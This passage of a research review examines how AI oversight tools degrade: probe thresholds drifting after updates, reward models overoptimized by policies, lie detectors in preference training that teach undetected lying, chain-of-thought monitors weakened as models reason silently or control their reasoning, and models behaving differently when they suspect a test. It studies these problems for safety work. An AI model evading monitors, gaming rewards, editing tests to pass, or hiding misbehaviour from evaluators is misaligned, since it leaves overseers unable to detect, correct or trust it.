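$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The predicted false-alarm rate is the share of moved scores at or above the old threshold.

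Suppose harmless prompts had a mean score of −4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the probe flagged any prompt scoring above 0.65. After an update, the mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 2.4. A prompt that scored 0 before the update was two standard deviations above the mean and below the threshold. If it stayed two standard deviations above the mean, it would now score −3 + 2 × 2.4 = 1.8, and the probe would flag it.

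Before seeing any Phase 2 scores, Shire and Kim predicted that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in at least 80% of cases. It did so in 90.5% of 63 cases (nine updates at seven layers each). But many of these cases were easy to get right because the false-alarm rate barely moved. In the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model came within that factor of the real change 77% of the time.

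The change in spread matters a lot. A simpler model that allowed only a shift explained 41% of those 22 cases. In Phase 1, where 120 cases had moved, the shift-only model explained 27% of them, while the two-moment model, which also allows the spread to change, explained 86%.

The two-moment model explains a change only after it has happened, because it calculates the false-alarm rate for a set of prompts from those same prompts' new scores. A developer can't use it to predict what an update will do.

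### Checking the false-alarm rate without new labels

A developer who still has the harmless prompts that set the threshold can run them through the updated model and estimate the new false-alarm rate. This needs no new labels, because a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model reads it. Shire and Kim estimate how many times higher the new rate is as

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

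where T is the threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The only other inputs are the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update. In the example above, the top of the fraction is 6.4% and the bottom is 1%, so G is 6.4. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The check assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which the two-moment model does not. But it is a fairer test of what a developer could do, because Shire and Kim calculated G from one set of harmless prompts and measured the real change on another.

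They compared it with several alternatives on 156 Phase 1 layer cells, which cover about half of each model's layers. In a typical split, about 103 of these cells were damaged, meaning that their false-alarm rate had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
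| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule found only two of the damaged cells, although it also requires labelled harmful prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between the old and new score distributions, detected the most damage. But it also flagged nearly half the undamaged cells, because a distribution can change without much effect on the share of prompts above the threshold.

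Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula. But with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the count starts at about ten, so a change of a few prompts can determine whether there is a warning. The formula uses all the scores, which helps when there are few of them. With only 200 stored prompts, it separated damaged from undamaged cells better than counting did.

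Neither method can detect a change that affects only harmful prompts. If an update lowered the scores of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, G would stay at 1 while the detection rate fell.

### Setting the threshold again

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the developer can reset the threshold using the same stored prompts, without changing the probe. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the developer scores them all with the updated model and places the threshold at about the tenth-highest score. In the nine Phase 1 cells, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

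These are averages over many random splits, and a developer gets only one. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples are needed. To measure a false-alarm rate p to within a relative error of r, with about 95% confidence, the number is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}$$

For a 1% target, keeping the error within half the target either way requires 1,600 examples, and keeping it within a quarter requires 6,400. With 1,000 examples the error is about 63% of the target, so the actual rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, which is still much better than 15%.

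Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, applies the same idea to the whole range of scores. After each retraining, a new conversion table turns the detector's raw scores into scores with a fixed meaning, so that 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.5 to 0.1%. One customer can block at 0.5 and another can send everything above 0.3 to a reviewer, and neither has to change its threshold when the detector is retrained. On credit card transactions, a table built from about 60,000 legitimate payments gave a false-alarm rate of 1.02% on new payments at the 1% setting. This test showed that the conversion works on new data, but it used a single detector and so did not test the conversion across a series of retrained models.

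Resetting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but doesn't ensure that the probe still detects harmful prompts as well as before. A probe that scored prompts at random would also flag 1% of harmless prompts after a reset, but it would flag only 1% of harmful ones. In the case where false alarms rose most, the probe detected 40% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it detected 79% with the old threshold and 35% once Shire and Kim had reset it. In most of the other Phase 1 cells, detection after the reset was close to or above its level before the update. A developer can find out whether detection has fallen only by testing the probe on prompts known to be harmful.

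How much resetting the threshold helps depends on how the update changed the scores. In Varshney's artificial example, a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost when the signal became weaker relative to noise. Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts each prompt's new score from its old one to distinguish a shift from a weaker signal before choosing a remedy.

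The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the probe will see. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Stored examples would be less useful for the coding assistant, because its detector scores outputs rather than prompts. Correct code from version 1 can't show how the detector will score correct code from version 2, so someone would first have to check new outputs from version 2.

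### Repairs that leave the threshold alone

A developer without a set of known harmless prompts might instead reset the threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the harmful prompts filled the highest ranks and pushed the threshold up. On the Aegis prompts, the detection rate fell to between 20% and 23%.

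A different problem arises if the developer uses live traffic to update the averages and standard deviations in the probe's standardisation. The original averages came from a training set in which half the prompts were harmful. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so its averages are closer to those of harmless prompts, and every prompt looks more harmful by comparison. False-alarm rates were 5 to 24 times their target, worse than with no repair in eight of nine cells. With the original half-and-half mix of prompts, they were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

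Realignment repairs a signal by translating new activations back into the old model's coordinates. It restored AUROC in Duan's tests, and Shire and Kim tested whether it also restores the false-alarm rate when the old threshold is kept. They applied it to the nine Phase 1 cells, the nine Phase 2 cells and nine controlled fine-tunes. AUROC stayed high throughout, as it had without any repair. But the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 with a map that could only rotate and shift the activations.

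Ridge regression tends to pull its predictions towards the average, which could narrow the spread of scores and change how many cross the threshold. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation had mixed results. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns a probe still has to measure its false-alarm rate and may have to set a new threshold.

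## How reward models lose validity as the model they train changes

In the cases so far, a developer changed the monitored model for some other reason, and the oversight signal became less valid as a side effect. With a reward model, training against the signal is what changes the monitored model. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of the policy's answers, and training then pushes the policy towards answers that score highly. After a while the policy writes answers unlike the ones people compared, and nobody has checked the reward model on such answers.

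Training shifts a model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### An example with long and short answers

Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and the long ones are correct 70% of the time and the short ones 40%. A crude reward model learns to give 1 point to a long answer and 0 to a short one. Training the policy against this reward model makes 90% of its answers long, but now only 50% of the long answers are correct, compared with 60% of the short ones.

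| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, correct | 350 of 500 | 450 of 900 |
| Short answers, correct | 200 of 500 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 51% |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The average reward nearly doubles while accuracy falls. The signal also reverses, although the AUROC stays close to 0.5 because most answers are now the same length. The reversal is clearer when the reward model compares one long and one short answer, exactly one of which is correct. If the two answers are independent, it picks the correct one 78% of the time before training and 40% afterwards.

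Long answers can become less reliable as a group even if no individual answer changes from right to wrong. Suppose that 400 of the original long answers were worked solutions, 325 of them correct, and 100 were padded guesses, 25 of them correct. After training, the policy writes the same number of worked solutions but 500 padded guesses, a quarter of them correct. It now writes short answers mainly to easy questions. The reward model can't distinguish worked solutions from padded guesses, so the rule it learned from the original long answers becomes less reliable as the share of padded guesses grows.

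### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

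They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n draws n answers to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

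This takes answers from the new policy π and averages the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under π than under the original policy π₀. If every answer were e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, the KL would be 2. For best-of-n, it is simply log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues defined the distance as d = √KL and found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

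$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline.

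Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might have learned that longer answers are always better. They had also seen policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones. Noise in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high-scoring answers partly selects for noise that raised the score. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold reward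 on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

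Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance.

Collecting fresh comparisons should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each, the reinforcement learning formula gives

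$$R = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The decline also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that training can exploit.

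Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the gain can be at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

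where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For small K, this is the same square-root rise that Gao and colleagues found. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, so Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the KL limit only as fast as log(pM).

Adding data raises that limit slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to log(pM), so if log(pM) was 10, the largest possible gain rises by about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But it levels off where the earlier curves turn down, so it shows when more optimisation stops helping, but not how much harm further optimisation does.

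### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the problem is covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the right label for each input doesn't. Here, the policy writes different answers, but people would still judge any given pair the same way. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters exactly reproduces the true relationship between inputs and labels.

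Covariate shift does lasting damage only when the reward model is also misspecified, meaning that it can't represent human preferences perfectly. With enough data, a reward model that could represent them perfectly would score every answer correctly, whichever policy wrote it. A misspecified one fits some answers at the expense of others, and the best overall fit depends on which answers are common. In the same way, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is wrong for the next. More comparisons from the original policy can't fix this, because they only improve the fit on the kinds of answers that policy writes.

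The correction is importance weighting, which makes old comparisons count more if the current policy is likely to write both answers. The weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}$$

In the example above, training makes the policy write padded guesses five times as often as before but leaves its rate of worked solutions unchanged. Counting each old padded guess five times gives the equivalent of 325 + 5 × 25 = 450 correct answers out of 900 long answers, or 50%. This matches the true figure after training and requires no new labels. A reward model fitted to the reweighted data would prefer short answers, and the policy would start to drift toward them, so the developer has to repeat the correction as training continues.

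Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its latest version instead of the original, because the corrected reward model should be accurate near the latest version. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred the policy's summaries of online posts to reference summaries.

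| Policy | Standard training | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. The gains on a chatbot task were about three percentage points. The method also raised the share of preferred summaries from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model.

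The reweighting itself may account for little of the improvement. Changing only the KL penalty and keeping the old reward model raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5% in a single run with Pythia 1B, compared with 68.6% after one correction and 71.7% after two.

The weights were also almost equal. Probability ratios for whole texts can be extremely large or small, so Ackermann and colleagues limited each ratio to at most 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A pair of answers that had become a billion times more likely counted at most 0.2% more than normal, and one that had become a billion times less likely counted about 2% less. Such weights seem unlikely to correct much drift. The full weights did work in a small artificial problem with two-dimensional actions, where standard training made the true reward fall after an early rise. That result supports the theory, but the language results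 are better evidence for training in stages than for reweighting.

### Matching answers from different sources

Another way to avoid new labels is to make the reward model ignore the differences between old and new data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from one source, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target, such as Korean. One part of the network, the critic, learns to distinguish source from target using the model's internal representations. The rest of the network learns to produce representations that the critic cannot distinguish, and also learns to predict the preferences in the labelled data.

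Wu and Choudhury prove a bound that explains the design:

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \tfrac{1}{2}L\,W$$

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, and L limits how fast the reward can change between similar inputs. Training is meant to reduce both terms.

Compared with a reward model trained only on the source data, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when moving from English to three other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when moving from clean text to noisy internet text. With ten labelled examples of safe and unsafe answers, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. DIAL did less well when moving from short arguments to full essays, where its rank correlation with human scores was 0.556. That was no better than two simpler methods, while a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855.

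None of these tests involved a policy that was drifting because of the reward model, which could be a harder case. Translating an answer into Korean shouldn't change whether people like it, so it makes sense for the reward model to ignore the language. But in the example with long and short answers, the new answers differ from the old ones mainly because more of them are padded guesses. Forcing the two sets to look alike to the reward model could teach it to treat padded guesses as worked solutions.

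### A reward that stayed accurate for 100 steps

A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, found that many reward models for reasoning tasks generalise poorly across subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats, and that their benchmark accuracy may not match their performance in training. But drift doesn't always make a reward model fail quickly. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tracked one through a full training run and found no sign of exploitation.

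The reward model has about 26 billion parameters. It reads a maths problem and an answer, without the answer key, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. It was calibrated once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then frozen. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems at every step, for a total of 25,600 answers over 100 steps. A program checked every answer against the key, for measurement only.

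The reward had an AUROC of 0.956 on these answers. Its average stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy didn't learn to inflate its scores. On a separate test of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. Answers grew about a quarter longer, as in the invented example, but they grew just as much when the answer key provided the reward, so the extra length here seems to have come from better reasoning.

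The stable gap is the most informative of these results. Rising accuracy would prove little, because the gold reward also rises early in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. But a flat gap could mean that the policy hadn't changed enough to expose the reward model's weaknesses, and a longer run might expose them. Errors can also cancel out in an average, for example if scores become too high for wrong answers and too low for right ones.

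The AUROC of 0.956 covers all the steps and problems together, so a decline in the last few steps would barely change it. The reward model also gets part of that score by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help training, because the policy learns only from differences between answers to the same problem. When just one of the eight answers was correct, the reward model ranked it first 59% of the time, which is far above the 12.5% expected by chance but less impressive than the AUROC.

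One run with a small policy isn't conclusive, but it shows that a reward model can remain accurate for 100 training steps, at least if it is about 15 times the size of the policy and the task has definite answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit could come from using a strong judge to train a weak policy. A harder test would use a policy about as capable as the reward model and continue training until the true reward stopped rising.

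In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the same policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it usually failed. The reward model overestimated the policy's accuracy, giving its answers an average 28% probability of being correct when 17% were, and its AUROC was 0.89. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on the separate test, but training with the answer key improved it by 3.1 points.

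A change in the error rate could explain why the scores went from too low to too high. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. The policy did better than that on the full set of problems and worse on the hard ones, so a fixed calibration would produce scores that were too low on the full set and too high on the hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

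### Lie detectors in preference labelling

The deception probes described earlier only monitored a model, but lie detectors can also be used in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* introduced SOLiD, a method that uses a detector to choose who labels each comparison. Suspicious answers go to an expensive, trusted labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who is easily fooled. The labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy. The study found that policies lied more when the detector caught fewer lies.

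Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. They used Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The detector was a linear probe on the original model's activations. Each comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one. Simulated labellers preferred the deceptive answer 73% of the time if the detector missed it, and 12% of the time if the detector caught it.

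If the detector catches 60% of lies, the lie wins only 0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 12% = 36% of comparisons, so on average the labels favour honest answers. But a reward model that can distinguish the lies the detector would miss can learn to score those above honest answers and penalise the others, which reverses the signal for undetected lies. The policy then learns to lie in ways the detector doesn't catch, even though the detector's verdicts are never part of its reward.

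Larger models produced fewer undetected lies overall. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the labelled data, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained policy's answers at 1 billion parameters and 14% at 405 billion. This downward trend was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Undetected lies can make up 14% of answers despite the 99% detection rate because that rate was measured on lies already in the data, and training favours lies the detector misses. The final evaluation also used its own fixed threshold, so the 99% and 14% figures aren't directly comparable.

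Hollinsworth and colleagues think the improvement with size came from the stage before reinforcement learning, when each model learned to imitate the preferred answers. Larger models lied less after this stage, and reinforcement learning kept every policy close to that starting point, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Better reward models didn't cause the improvement. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more thoroughly. Stronger optimisation would let the policy move further towards answers the reward model scores highly, so the favourable trend might not hold.

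The method also depends on which dataset the detector is trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of lies and measured what share of honest answers the detector flagged. A detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At those higher Qwen rates, the trusted labeller would have to read about half of all honest answers, which removes most of the savings.

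A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text written by other models and then applied to the policy's own answers. When set to catch a high share of lies, it flagged more than half of the honest answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training the detector on the policy's own answers reduced these false alarms, but this requires labelled lies and honest answers from that policy.

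## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

A monitor, usually another language model, can read what a reasoning model writes before it answers. The monitor has more information than a grader that sees only final answers, and it responds to what the reasoning says, not just to hedging words like "maybe". For example, a coding agent might write that it can't fix a bug and will edit the failing test instead. The monitor can detect this from the reasoning, even though the finished patch may look fine.

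A model's written reasoning is usually called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. But a developer can lose this advantage by changing only the monitored model.

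### What the monitor assumes

The monitor works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters and what it writes reflects what it does. Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect both. It favours reasoning that leads to good answers, so the text should contain working that the model uses.

A more capable model has less need to write out its reasoning, because it can get further on a problem using only the internal computation it does for each token.

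Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that earlier training relied mostly on data that people had written or judged, while newer methods often reward only the outcome and so may give a model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. Developers can also unintentionally select for reasoning that omits cheating. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and discards the four whose reasoning mentions cheating, the remaining six include the honest versions and any that cheat without mentioning it.

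Suppose, as a made-up example, that a monitor catches 90% of bad cases when the reasoning contains evidence of them and 10% when it doesn't. As with careless slips and coherent mistakes, the overall detection rate is a weighted average of the two. If an older model leaves evidence in 90% of bad cases, the monitor catches 82% of them. If a newer model leaves evidence in only 40%, the same monitor catches 42%. Raising the detection rate to 99% for cases with evidence would increase the newer model's total only to about 46%.

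### Maths problems solved without written working

AISI measures how much a model can do without writing anything down. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The researchers gave models maths problems to solve without written working and rated each problem's difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

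AISI's estimate for Astra in September had been 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes two caveats about that estimate from OpenAI's documentation: testing time was short, and the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar jump. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

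*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, applied 37 of these benchmarks to Astra.

| Measurement | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, maths only | at most about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Redwood's benchmarks | 3 minutes (GPT-5.5) | probably 15–40 minutes |

The second estimate for Astra is rough, because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. On the shorter-answer benchmarks alone, the fitted horizon was two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The assumption is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. With only one imaginary benchmark,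 of two-hour tasks, the estimate was 1.1 hours.

The raw scores are firmer evidence. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 39% on competition maths and Astra scored 77%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 28% and 92%. Leaked maths problems therefore can't explain the whole jump, though puzzle answers can leak too. The same research project had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra seems to have passed that mark within months.

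A horizon of 19 minutes doesn't mean that a model reliably does 19 minutes' worth of thinking unseen. The fitted curve is approximately

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{0.55}}$$

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and p is the chance of success after correcting for guessing. The curve is shallow. With h at 19 minutes, success reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half. The horizon also varies enormously by task, from 15 seconds on one type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours on a test of spotting sabotage in another agent's actions. So a maths result can't tell a developer how much planning a model could do silently in some other kind of work.

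A model that can reason silently will not necessarily do so. Redwood Research describes its measure as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it, but a monitor's detection rate depends on how much reasoning the model actually leaves out.

### Model size, reasoning length and training

OpenAI's 2025 study measured monitorability more directly, with 13 evaluations. Some changed the task, for example by planting a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had used to solve a problem, or predict a property of the output, such as whether the model had cheated. The summary score is called g-mean². In its basic form it is d(1 − f), the detection rate times the share of good cases that the monitor does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything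 scores zero.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, presumably because the monitor had more to read. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and didn't fall much afterwards.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained models using amounts of computing power that varied a hundredfold in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of data). It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". But it trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs could explain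 part of the pattern.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that allowing longer responses in training made the model less monitorable in most subject areas. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning improves monitorability, which came from varying how long an already trained model reasons. But a developer can't assume that every change that lengthens the reasoning will help. The study also found that training on hard problems gave much smaller gains in monitorability than training on easy or medium ones, and suggests that the model solved hard problems too rarely to develop consistent habits of reasoning.

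The reassuring result about reinforcement learning covered only two runs, and OpenAI warned that larger runs might differ. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

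OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Flags alone can't establish this because, leaving false alarms aside, their number would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as large a share of it. OpenAI also tested Astra's actions directly and found fewer destructive or unauthorised ones. That supports the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the detection rate was the same for both models.

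The cause of Astra's decline is disputed. OpenAI told Mills (2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. The company attributes the change to greater capability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater capability alone to explain. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation before it writes anything, but OpenAI says Astra uses only a little of it.

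Later research at OpenAI makes both explanations plausible in general. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architecture changes and better pretraining, meaning lower perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token), improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the same link. If this link holds, a developer who improves a base model in the most common way, by lowering its perplexity, will also tend to weaken the monitor.

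The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models became less able to control it with more training after pretraining. By November, it had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. When researchers instructed models to evade monitors, some recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones.

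Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra stage of training that encourages the reasoning to retain information about the output, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will look for. This training substantially restored monitorability in models where researchers had deliberately degraded it. In undegraded models, it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks, both by monitors that read the reasoning and by activation probes. But the extra training also updates the model, so a detection rate measured beforehand may no longer apply.

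### When a model suspects a test

Validation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the results can be wrong even for the model the developer tested.

AISI found that, in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

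The 96% measures how often Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, not how it behaved. The model may have considered this without believing it, and a model that does believe it is in a test may still act as it would anywhere else. Interpreting the figure also requires a comparison with ordinary use. If the same thought came up in 90% of real tasks, the test would be fairly representative in this respect.

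The problem arises if the thought is rare in use and affects behaviour. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without that suspicion. The overall rate is

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs, the test would show a misbehavior rate of about 1.2%. If it suspected a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use would be 4.6%, nearly four times as high. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it suspected a test, the suspicion would make no difference.

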